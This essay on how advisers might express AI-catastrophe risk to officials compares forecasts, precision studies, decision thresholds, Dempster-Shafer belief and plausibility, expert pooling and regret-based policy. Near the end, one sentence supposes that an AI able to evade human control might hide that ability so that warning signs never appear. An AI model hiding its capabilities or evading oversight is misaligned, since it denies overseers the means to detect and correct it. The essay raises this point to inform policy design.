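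Astronomers can deduce the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact. They have recorded thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how often larger ones should occur, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. For AI, some researchers estimate when machines will match humans by assuming that this takes about as much computation as a human brain performs. That assumption is much weaker than the physics of asteroids, and it has no bearing on whether humans would lose control. Each input to Joseph Carlsmith's six-step calculation is a judgment, even though the calculation looks more like a theory.

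Narayanan and Kapoor developed this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They call a risk "speculative" if nobody knows whether it is zero and further research could settle the matter. For example, early that year astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and better measurements settled which. Narayanan and Kapoor put an AI takeover in this category. They exclude nuclear war because a 10% chance of war in the next decade mostly reflects events that have not happened yet.

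The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's research group, rejects this distinction in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Both risks could depend mostly on unknown facts, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan or whether future AI systems will pursue goals of their own. The group concedes that AI risk is harder to forecast.

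The AI Futures Project also compares the idea of speculative risk with the early debate on Covid-19. On March 3, 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. "Growthers" projected the growth in infections forward and expected a pandemic, while "base-raters" thought very bad outcomes unlikely because the world rarely changes that fast. The AI Futures Project argues that governments should have acted on their best guess at the time, and that great uncertainty about a danger does not justify acting as if it didn't exist. It chose this example in hindsight, though it also mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, a fear that came to nothing. Covid-19 also had a growth rate that anyone could check each day, and there is no similar measure for an AI takeover.

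### Judging forecasters by their records

Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster has only personal judgment. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found ordinary speculation. One idea was that an AI system might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity.

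Narayanan and Kapoor compare trusting the forecasters with the best records to trusting someone who is excellent at predicting elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. They add that even a long record would not reveal someone who exaggerates small risks. They show this with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. F knows and reports the true probability of every event. G knows it too but never reports less than 1%, so G calls a one-in-a-million event a 1% event.

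Forecaster F is better, but the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than one percentage point. With the Brier score, their average difference is less than one millionth, while luck changes each score by far more. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a trillion forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, each would need about a hundred million.

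They go too far in concluding that this kind of exaggeration is undetectable in practice, because their calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, luck would affect them almost equally, and about 100,000 questions would be enough to detect it under either scoring rule. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. A forecasting organization could run such a test with questions about rare accidents, storms or bankruptcies. But the test would show only that someone is good at judging those rare events, so the comparison with elections and aliens would still apply.

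Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, so an unsure forecaster is safer giving an estimate near the top of their range. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The rule rewards reporting the mean, about 3.4%, although the middle value of 0.1% may seem closer to what the person believes. The mean is still the right number for an official weighing costs.

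A public number also makes a forecaster accountable. If AI keeps improving faster than a forecaster predicted, officials have reason to give less weight to that person's assurances that progress will stall. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this works for forecasts of what AI will be able to do, if the question is well chosen. As a counterexample, they cite a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. The forecast was 96%, but the question defined intelligence by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They agreed with the forecast but thought policymakers could learn very little from it.

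Numbers also let a listener check whether someone's views are consistent, though consistent views can still be wrong. Suppose a skeptic puts the risk of AI extinction at one in a million, but would raise that estimate to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. If the skeptic gives such an attack a 1% chance, these numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the skeptic's present estimate. Nobody could have found this mistake if the skeptic had just said "very unlikely".

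### Justifying a policy to people who disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government needs reasons it can give to the public. They say a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on publishing powerful AI models for anyone to download. Such a ban would hurt many companies and researchers, and a minister would need to give them a better justification than a forecasting panel's estimate of 3%.

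Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay offers some evidence that this matters in practice. In 2024, a coalition of scholars and companies protecting their own interests opposed an AI safety bill in California. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, the scholars mostly thought the government was exceeding its authority, because its reasons for the bill convinced only people who already shared the bill's assumptions.

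The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply this standard to the harms that worry them, such as AI entrenching discrimination or eroding social trust. Nobody has a precise model of those risks either, and reasonable people disagree about them. A citizen who puts the risk of extinction at 10% could also reasonably object to a government that lets companies impose it. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, so they would not give this objection the same weight as a citizen's objection to restrictions. Forecasts can't settle that disagreement because it is about what governments owe people.

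Their argument is stronger against unexplained numbers than against numbers in general. They praise the 2022 tournament for publishing its participants' reasons, and tell policymakers to ignore surveys that give only combined figures. A minister could publish Carlsmith's six steps and invite critics to challenge any of them, but the AI Impacts median of 5% comes with no comparable reasoning to publish.

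Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that help across a range of possible risks, "even if the risk is negligible". They oppose restrictions on AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase the danger. Critics argue that if nobody can estimate the risk of extinction, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would raise it. They add that a policy chosen to suit every possibility should also work if the risk is high.

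In November 2025, the two sides published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Kokotajlo was one of its five authors. Without agreeing on any probability of catastrophe, they agreed that AI developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should test AI systems, and that the law should protect whistleblowers better. They also want governments to hire people who understand AI, and they would not let current AI systems control data centers or nuclear weapons.

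Opponents can agree on a forecast and still be wrong. According to the same statement, AI will not be able to discover new science independently in early 2029. That already looks doubtful, since AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in September 2026.

Neither side has given up its position. Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their essay into a book for publication in 2027, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains why they find it hard to reach a middle ground with Kokotajlo's group. Kokotajlo still gives officials probabilities, but the 50% he gave senators in September 2026 was for AI research being automated by a stated date, which is closer to the kind of forecast Narayanan and Kapoor accept. In May 2026 Lohn accepted that expert judgment may be the best evidence available but suggested that officials ask for something other than a probability.

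### Testing for false precision

A number is falsely precise if it is more exact than the forecaster's knowledge supports. Intelligence agencies have long cited false precision as a reason to prefer words to numbers. A leading textbook on intelligence asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from the analyst's greater conviction.

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested whether the detail in precise forecasts was just noise, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015. The 380 questions covered world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a broader category. With three equal categories, for example, every forecast above 67% became about 83%. If the extra detail had been noise,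 this rounding would have left the Brier scores unchanged or improved them.

The table shows how much worse the scores became on the median question.

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| the seven bands of the US directive | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| seven equal bands | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| three bands, like low, moderate and high confidence | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| two bands, like "we judge that it will" or "won't" | 22.1% | 141.7% |

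The fine detail in the forecasts therefore carried some real information, even though most of them came from judgment instead of a formula. Once the researchers adjusted for overall accuracy, people with little mathematical skill benefited from precision about as much as others did. An hour of training in probability also helped. The superforecasters' percentage losses are so large partly because their scores were already very good, so a small loss is a large share of the total.

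Friedman and colleagues present the results as a case for numbers. The case is strong against scales with two or three categories but much weaker against the official American scale, because any official would find a loss of 0.9% hard to notice. The main reason to print a number beside a word is still that readers misunderstand the word. The study could not measure that misunderstanding, because rounding to a category's midpoint assumes that readers know exactly what the category means.

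The results are least encouraging for precise estimates at the low end of the scale, where most estimates of AI catastrophe fall. When the researchers rounded every forecast between 0 and 14% to the middle of that band, the superforecasters' scores became 32% worse on the median question, while the scores of forecasters as a whole became 0.5% better. This suggests that exact small probabilities are useful when they come from the best forecasters, but that most people's are no better than a rough category.

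Friedman and colleagues warn that their data do not cover forecasts several years ahead. Participants made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed. The method also needs outcomes, so nobody can use it on forecasts of extinction. Still, each question in the study was about a single event, such as a particular election, so uniqueness alone does not make a precise number meaningless. But the participants had news to follow and soon had results to learn from, while forecasters of AI catastrophe have much less of both.

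How precise an AI risk estimate should be depends on how steady the forecaster's judgment is. Carlsmith's estimate moved between 1% and 10% from day to day, so a second digit would add no information. The essay *My P(doom) is 17.42%* gives four digits. Its author had recently raised the figure, mostly because the calculation method changed and only modestly because of new evidence. The figure was 42.22% before the author adjusted it for other considerations. When the choice of method can more than halve an estimate, "somewhere between 10 and 50%" would be a fairer summary.

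However, rounding all the way to a verbal probability would usually lose too much information. "Remote chance" covers both 0.38% and one in a million, and a forecaster who cannot tell 3% from 4% may still have good reasons for thinking the risk is well above one in a million. For AI catastrophe, "a few percent" or "about one in a thousand" is often as precise as the forecaster's knowledge allows.

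### When a rough probability is enough

An official deciding on a safeguard needs to know whether the risk is high enough to justify it, not the exact risk. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and halves the probability, p, of losing 1,000 units. Its expected benefit is half of p times 1,000, or 500p, which exceeds the cost if p is above 0.2%.

At 0.38%, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction, the benefit is 1.9 units. At 25%, the estimate of the concerned group in Lohn's brief, it is 125. These forecasters disagree by a factor of 66 and should still both support the safeguard. At the skeptics' 0.1%, the benefit is only half a unit, so they should oppose it. With a different cost, the same three estimates divide differently:

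| Cost of the safeguard | Pays if the risk exceeds | At 0.1% | At 0.38% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 units | 0.02% | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 unit | 0.2% | no | yes | yes |
| 10 units | 2% | no | no | yes |
| 200 units | 40% | no | no | no |

People with very different estimates of the probability of catastrophe can support audits and whistleblower protections, because these measures impose a small burden compared with halting AI development. This may be part of the reason the 2025 joint statement was possible.

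The 0.2% threshold partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, since an estimate can be badly wrong and still lead to the right decision. If the true risk were a hundred times lower than 25%, it would still be above the threshold. But halving the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would reverse the decision, and much larger shifts are possible. Changing the format of a survey question once lowered the public's median estimate 600,000-fold. Narayanan and Kapoor trust the superforecasters more than the AI experts but say that even their figures may be vast overestimates, so they would not accept the 0.38% estimate as showing that the risk is above the threshold.

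A minister who refuses to give an estimate but rejects the safeguard because of its cost is still acting as if the risk were below 0.2%. The public can ask for reasons for that judgment too.

The size of the loss matters as much as the probability. If extinction counts as 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.02% and the skeptics should support the safeguard too. Some people count everyone who might ever live, which makes the loss practically unlimited and the threshold practically zero, so any safeguard would be worth any price. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward is reason enough to believe in God. An official can avoid this problem by stating how large a loss the calculation assumes and checking whether the decision changes if the loss is ten times smaller.

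The calculation also assumes that the safeguard halves the risk. If it removes only 1% of the risk, the threshold rises from 0.2% to 10%. So two officials who agree on the danger could still disagree about the safeguard because one doubts that it works.

Side effects can reverse the result. Suppose the safeguard halves the original risk but creates a new 0.1% chance of the same loss. This adds 1 unit of expected loss to the safeguard's direct cost of 1 unit, for a total of 2. The threshold doubles to 0.4%, so the official who believes the original risk is 0.38% should now reject the safeguard.

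*AI as Normal Technology* argues that licenses and limits on who may build powerful AI have side effects. If a few companies supply everyone, a single flaw can affect all their customers at once, as happened with attacks on Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer researchers would also be able to study the most advanced systems. The AI Futures Project thinks this case is far too thin. It asks whether a government could cut off money to terrorists more easily with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

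Neither side has measured these effects. An official who puts the original risk at 25% has a strong reason to find out what they are, because making a large risk 10% larger does much more harm than making a tiny risk 10% larger. A high estimate therefore favors action only if the official also has reason to believe the action helps.

### Anchors, lost caveats and vague words

People who are unsure of a number tend to stay close to the first one they hear, even when it is irrelevant. titotal describes an experiment in which participants gave higher guesses for the number of African countries in the United Nations if they had just seen a roulette wheel stop at a high number. A minister who hears "25%" at the start of a briefing on AI may be influenced in the same way, and the adviser cannot undo this by explaining afterwards that the number is a guess.

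Published estimates can also anchor forecasters. The organizers of the 2022 tournament could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect participants in any similar tournament to start from the 2022 medians, which are now public, because everyone knows that everyone else has seen them. Later estimates might then move closer together without anyone having learned more about AI.

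An adviser could ask officials to write down their own estimates before hearing anyone else's. This protects them from anchoring on the expert's estimate, but they can anchor on their own instead. The climate policymakers in Paris gave their own estimates first, and mostly changed them only a little when they saw the evidence.

Estimates can also lose their caveats when they are repeated. A headline may print "10%" and leave out that it was a wild guess. Even with the caveats, people may interpret the size of a number differently from the forecaster. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission until 2025, baffled experts by describing herself as a techno-optimist because her P(doom), or probability of an AI catastrophe, was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasters turn vague fears into exact-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They would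 rather drop the numbers. They praise the bluntness of a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research group, though they disagree with it. The statement calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority and gives no probability.

Like the UN panel's "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", the "global priority" wording lets the people who sign it disagree privately about the odds. It also leaves listeners to decide what it calls for, so a minister can take it to mean a new agency or a paragraph in a speech. In the hostage-rescue experiment by Friedman and colleagues, officials who saw numbers were more cautious than those who saw words, which is evidence against the worry that numbers make leaders reckless.

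Narayanan and Kapoor are themselves clearer when they use a number. They write that governments should prepare for the possibility that the risk is "negligible", which could mean almost anything. But they also remark that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist, which puts their limit for that label at around 0.015%. Readers can compare that figure directly with the superforecasters' 0.38%.

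An adviser who doesn't want to give an estimate can give a threshold for action instead: "This safeguard is worth its cost if you think the chance of losing control of AI by 2050 is above 0.2%." The official still has to judge whether the chance is that high, and 0.2% could become an anchor. But the sentence contains no forecast, so a journalist would find it harder to quote as one.

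## Ranges, belief and plausibility as alternatives to a single number

An adviser who doesn't trust a point estimate of 5% can write "1% to 20%" instead. The range looks more honest, but it could mean at least four things:

- Several experts disagree. The lowest estimate is 1% and the highest is 20%.
- One expert is unsure, but is 90% confident of settling somewhere between 1% and 20% after more study.
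- The chance is 1% in one scenario and 20% in another.
- The evidence rules out anything below 1% or above 20%, and gives no reason to prefer any number in between.

Mathematicians call the last kind a probability interval, and the wider subject imprecise probability. *The intersection probability* (Cuzzolin, 2022) gives the example of a gambler who faces ten doors, each leading to a different roulette wheel. If the worst wheel gives a 1% chance of winning and the best gives 20%, a gambler who doesn't know which door they will go through can say only that their chance of winning is between 1% and 20%.

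### When a range settles a decision

An official who hears that a risk is "1% to 20%" can easily choose a safeguard that is worth its cost at any risk above 0.2%, because the whole range lies above that threshold. If the safeguard costs ten times as much, the threshold rises to 2%, which falls inside the range, so the range alone doesn't show whether the safeguard is worth its cost.

The official could plan for the worst case and use 20%, or turn the range back into a single number. Cuzzolin proposes a rule for this that sets each outcome's probability the same fraction of the way up its interval. With only two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, the rule always gives the midpoint, here 10.5%. That number depends almost entirely on the top of the range. If the adviser lowered the bottom from 1% to one in a million, the midpoint would only fall to about 10%.

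A wide range also lets readers choose the end they prefer, as two conflicting estimates do. In two studies, Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues found that people's worldviews affected which part of a numerical range they thought most likely (*Seeing What You Want to See*, 2017). The effect was smaller when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. An adviser who gives a range should therefore state what kind it is and whether the middle is more likely than the ends.

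Quoting only one end of a range also changes the message. Teigen notes that "more than 100 people" suggests a crowd, while "less than 200" suggests that too few came. Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" similarly directs attention to higher numbers. Teigen also reports that people use the width of a range to judge expertise, so an adviser who honestly says "1% to 20%" may seem to know less than one who says "4% to 6%".

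The Paris climate experiment is probably the closest test of ranges on officials, but its charts showed a range of temperatures, which is easier to picture than a range of probabilities.

### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn suggests giving officials two numbers that measure evidence. The brief's example is again the die with one star, two blank faces and three faces that nobody has seen. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim. Only one face in six is known to have a star, so the Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against the claim. Two faces are known to be blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between the two numbers, 3/6, is ignorance. If someone read the hidden faces, both numbers would equal the ordinary probability.

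The terms "belief" and "plausibility" come from Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Its main innovation is to let analysts give weight to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, describe an expert who thinks there is a 30% chance that component A caused a system to fail, and knows nothing about components B and C. A conventional analyst might give B and C 35% each, which implies knowledge the expert doesn't have. In Dempster-Shafer theory, the analyst gives 70% to "B or C" without splitting it between them.

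Evidence for a claim and evidence against it also don't have to add up to 100%. In Lohn's example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The accusation gives 80% Belief in Mustard's guilt but no evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness might still have named the right person.

Plausibility can mislead an official who takes the word in its everyday sense. A made-up danger that nobody has studied has a Belief of zero and a Plausibility of 100%. Lohn acknowledges that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and thinks these could motivate stronger policies. But a high Plausibility may show only that nobody has looked for evidence against the claim, so officials can't use it to rank risks.

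### What an expert might mean by 25%

Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, the numbers are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. To get a probability, Lohn divides the first number by the sum of the first two, which gives 1/3 for the die.

This formula can produce the 25% that the concerned group gave for an existential catastrophe from very different views. Lohn also suggests that some experts who say "25%" may really be stating a Belief, as in the last row.

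| Certainty for, certainty against, ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability by Lohn's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose two experts both put the probability of catastrophe at 25%. The first knows everything relevant and thinks the outcome is a matter of chance, like drawing a card of one particular suit from a pack. The second knows almost nothing, and the little evidence they have points three to one against catastrophe. An official should treat these estimates differently, because more research might change the second completely but would not change the first.

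Lohn shows that the skeptics and the concerned group could have the same Belief. The skeptics' 0.1% fits [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], and the concerned group's 25% fits [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. The two groups would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Lohn doubts that this is what happened, because the groups gave different arguments on both sides, but this can't be checked because nobody asked them to rate the evidence for and against catastrophe separately.

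The formula itself has a serious weakness, shown in the last row of the table. That expert has some evidence for catastrophe, none against it and a great deal of ignorance, yet the formula yields certainty of catastrophe. It would give the same result for [0.01, 0, 0.99].

This happens because the formula leaves out ignorance. Using it amounts to assuming that the unseen evidence would divide in the same proportion as the evidence already seen. That is a reasonable guess for a die with half its faces showing, but a risky one for the expert in the second row, who has seen 0.4% of the evidence.

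Other methods count the ignorance, and they give other answers for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]:

| Method | What it does with ignorance | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Lohn's formula | leaves it out | 25% |
| Pignistic transformation | splits it equally between the two outcomes | about 50% |
| Plausibility transformation | compares the Plausibilities of the two outcomes | about 50% |
| *Belief Calculus*, with a base rate of 1% | multiplies it by the base rate | 1.1% |

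Specialists still disagree about which conversion method is right. Cobb and Shenoy, in *On the plausibility transformation method for translating belief function models*, argue for the plausibility transformation over the pignistic one, although the two give similar results here. The base rate matters far more than the choice between them. With a base rate of 50%, the last method would also give about 50%, and AI catastrophe has no agreed base rate. An official who receives a triplet should therefore ask anyone who converts it into a probability what they assumed about the unknown part.

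### Combining two experts

Lohn's second use for the theory is to combine experts' views. In the brief's example, expert A is 15% certain of catastrophe and expert B is 20% certain. Suppose first that neither has any ignorance, so their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst multiplies each part of A's view by each part of B's:

- Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
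- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so the combined Belief is 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2%. Under Yager's rule, the analyst counts the conflict as ignorance. Belief is then 3%, and Plausibility is 3% plus 29%, or 32%.

The results change again if the experts' remaining 85% and 80% stand for ignorance, or if the analyst trusts each expert only 30%:

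| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ignorance | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| No ignorance | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The rest is all ignorance | either | 32% | 100% |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

If one expert says 15% and another says 20%, their combined Belief can be anywhere from 3% to 32%. Lohn calls this variation an important shortcoming.

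The 4.2% is lower than either expert's estimate because Dempster's rule treats the two estimates as independent evidence against catastrophe. By the same rule, five experts who each said 20% would give a combined figure of 0.1%, so a minister who consulted more experts worried about the risk could end up with a much lower estimate of it.

That result also depends on treating 50% as the neutral starting point. Suppose both experts had started at 1%, and separate evidence had then raised one's estimate to 15% and the other's to 20%. Ordinary probability theory would combine these into about 81%, because each expert found independent evidence of danger. The same two estimates can therefore justify 4% or 81%, depending on what the experts believed before they saw the evidence.

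AI experts mostly read the same papers and test results, so treating their evidence as independent is hard to defend. For experts who interpret shared evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds when there are two outcomes and no belief is assigned to ignorance. For these two experts it gives about 17%, which is between their estimates. An official who sees a combined figure outside the range of the individual estimates should ask why the analyst thinks the experts' evidence is independent.

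### The objections of Zadeh and Pearl

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that Dempster's rule can give absurd results when sources conflict. Sentz and Ferson describe his example, in which one doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumor, while a second gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a brain tumor. The tumor is the only diagnosis both doctors allow, so after the analyst discards the conflict, Dempster's rule makes the tumor 100% certain.

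The same could happen with AI. If one expert is 99% sure of an AI takeover, another is 99% sure that there will be no catastrophe, and both put 1% on an AI-assisted epidemic, the rule would assign 100% belief to the epidemic.

*Zadeh Example* reports a 2005 reply by Rolf Haenni, who argued that the fault lies mainly in how people model the case, because doctors make mistakes and the model should allow for them. If the analyst treats 10% of each doctor's view as ignorance, Dempster's rule gives about 47% each to meningitis and concussion and only 1% to the tumor. This is a good defense of the rule, but a small change in how far the analyst trusts the doctors can then move the figure for the tumor from 100% to 1%.

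Judea Pearl, another computer scientist, objected to Belief itself in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), arguing that it measures the probability that the evidence proves a claim, whereas people usually want the probability that the claim is true. An engineer repairing a circuit would wait too long if they replaced only parts they could prove were faulty. A minister who waits for a high Belief in AI catastrophe before acting could make the same mistake.

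Pearl also shows that decisions based on Belief can be inconsistent. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter chooses his guess by tossing a coin. Paul has a 50% chance of winning, but his Belief in winning is zero, because neither result of the toss proves that Peter will be right. If Paul learns which sandwich Mary made, his Belief rises to 50%, whether it is ham or turkey. An official who relied on Belief might therefore pay for a study that would lead to the same decision whatever it found.

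Pearl found that Dempster-Shafer theory can't properly represent a pair of conditional estimates when the probability of each scenario is unknown. This further objection matters more for AI, because so many AI estimates are conditional. For example, the forecasting panel of 2026 put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Anyone who accepts both numbers should put the overall chance between them, but the usual workaround multiplies them, which gives a Belief of 0.2%, lower than in either scenario.

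Lohn quotes Pearl's remark that Belief and Plausibility "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". But in the next sentence of his paper, Pearl writes that the available methods for combining evidence can't make use of this richness and that simpler methods compete with them. Pearl's paper therefore supports using Belief and Plausibility to describe evidence much more than it supports the methods for combining it.

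One of Pearl's observations does support Lohn's questions. Someone who says "I think it's true, but I'm only 20% sure" expects the listener to become more confident, even if the listener started at 50%. The 20% describes the strength of the speaker's evidence. An AI researcher who says "20%" may also be describing the strength of their evidence, and an official can find out only by asking.

### Two extra questions for experts

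Officials can follow Lohn's main recommendation without using any of the formulas. They should keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, but also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

An expert could answer in words. For loss of control, the answer might be that laboratory tests show some of the necessary behavior, that nobody has shown today's safeguards would hold against much more capable systems, and that most of what matters is unknown. This tells a minister more than "25%" does. Officials in an experiment at the US National War College used separate statements of this kind sensibly, but the experiment did not include Belief or Plausibility, and Lohn reports no test of either on officials.

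The numerical versions also can't be checked against events. If an expert gives a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%, either a catastrophe or its absence would be consistent with those numbers. A forecaster who says 25% every time will eventually build a record that can be checked. Lohn accepts that experts may be less accurate with the new measures, since they have had more practice with probabilities, but argues that the aim is to describe risk better as well as to measure it.

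### Policies that work across many scenarios

A government can also start from its policy options and ask how each would perform if the risk were low, moderate or high. Researchers call this decision-making under deep uncertainty, where "deep" means the people involved don't know the probabilities or can't agree on them. They test each policy against many possible futures, identify the conditions in which it fails, and look for changes that would make it fail less often or less badly.

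A well-known example is the Thames Estuary 2100 plan for London's flood defenses, which England's Environment Agency published in 2012. Its planners prepared for a sea level rise of about 90 centimeters by 2100 and checked what they would do if it reached 2.7 meters, without needing to agree on a probability for each possible rise. For each measure, from higher walls to a new barrier, they worked out how much water it could hold back and how long it would take to build. The agency monitors the sea level and other indicators so that it can start each project in time. In 2023 it moved the deadline for raising some defenses from 2065 to 2050.

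Officials can compare policies without assigning probabilities to possible futures by calculating regret, which is how much worse a policy turns out in a given future than the best policy for that future. In an invented example, an AI catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and the risk is either 0.1% or 25%. Audits cost 1 unit and remove a fifth of the risk. Halting the most advanced AI development costs 100 units and removes nine-tenths of it. A government could also begin with audits and halt development if warning signs appear, but because this halt would come later, it would remove only seven-tenths of the risk.

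| Policy | Expected loss if the risk is 0.1% | Expected loss if the risk is 25% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 1 | 250 | 125 |
| Audits | 1.8 | 201 | 76 |
| Halt now | 100.1 | 125 | 99 |
| Audits, then a halt if warning signs appear | 1.8 | 176 | 51 |

Audits followed by a possible halt are never the best choice, but their largest regret is smaller than that of any other option. An official could defend this policy both to people who believe the risk is 0.1% and to people who believe it is 25%.

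People can still argue about probability under this method, because someone must decide which futures to include. If the government had only the first three policies to choose from, audits would have the smallest regret, but raising the higher risk from 25% to 30% would make an immediate halt the better choice. People who wanted a halt would then have a reason to insist on 30%, and their opponents to dismiss it.

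The adaptive policy also depends on warning signs appearing early enough. Tide gauges record the sea's slow rise, but an AI system that could evade human control might also be able to hide that ability. If no sign came before the catastrophe, the policy would do no better than audits alone, with an expected loss of 201 units at the higher risk.

Some AI companies already use a simple version of this approach. OpenAI's "High" capability category, for example, depends on what a system might be able to do, not on the probability of an attack. Governments could set similar triggers in advance, for example by requiring outside testing once an AI system can complete month-long software projects alone. Officials would still have to choose the trigger, and one set too late could do far more harm than one set too early. But they could debate it based on what AI systems can do, which they can measure,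 without agreeing on whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% or 25%.
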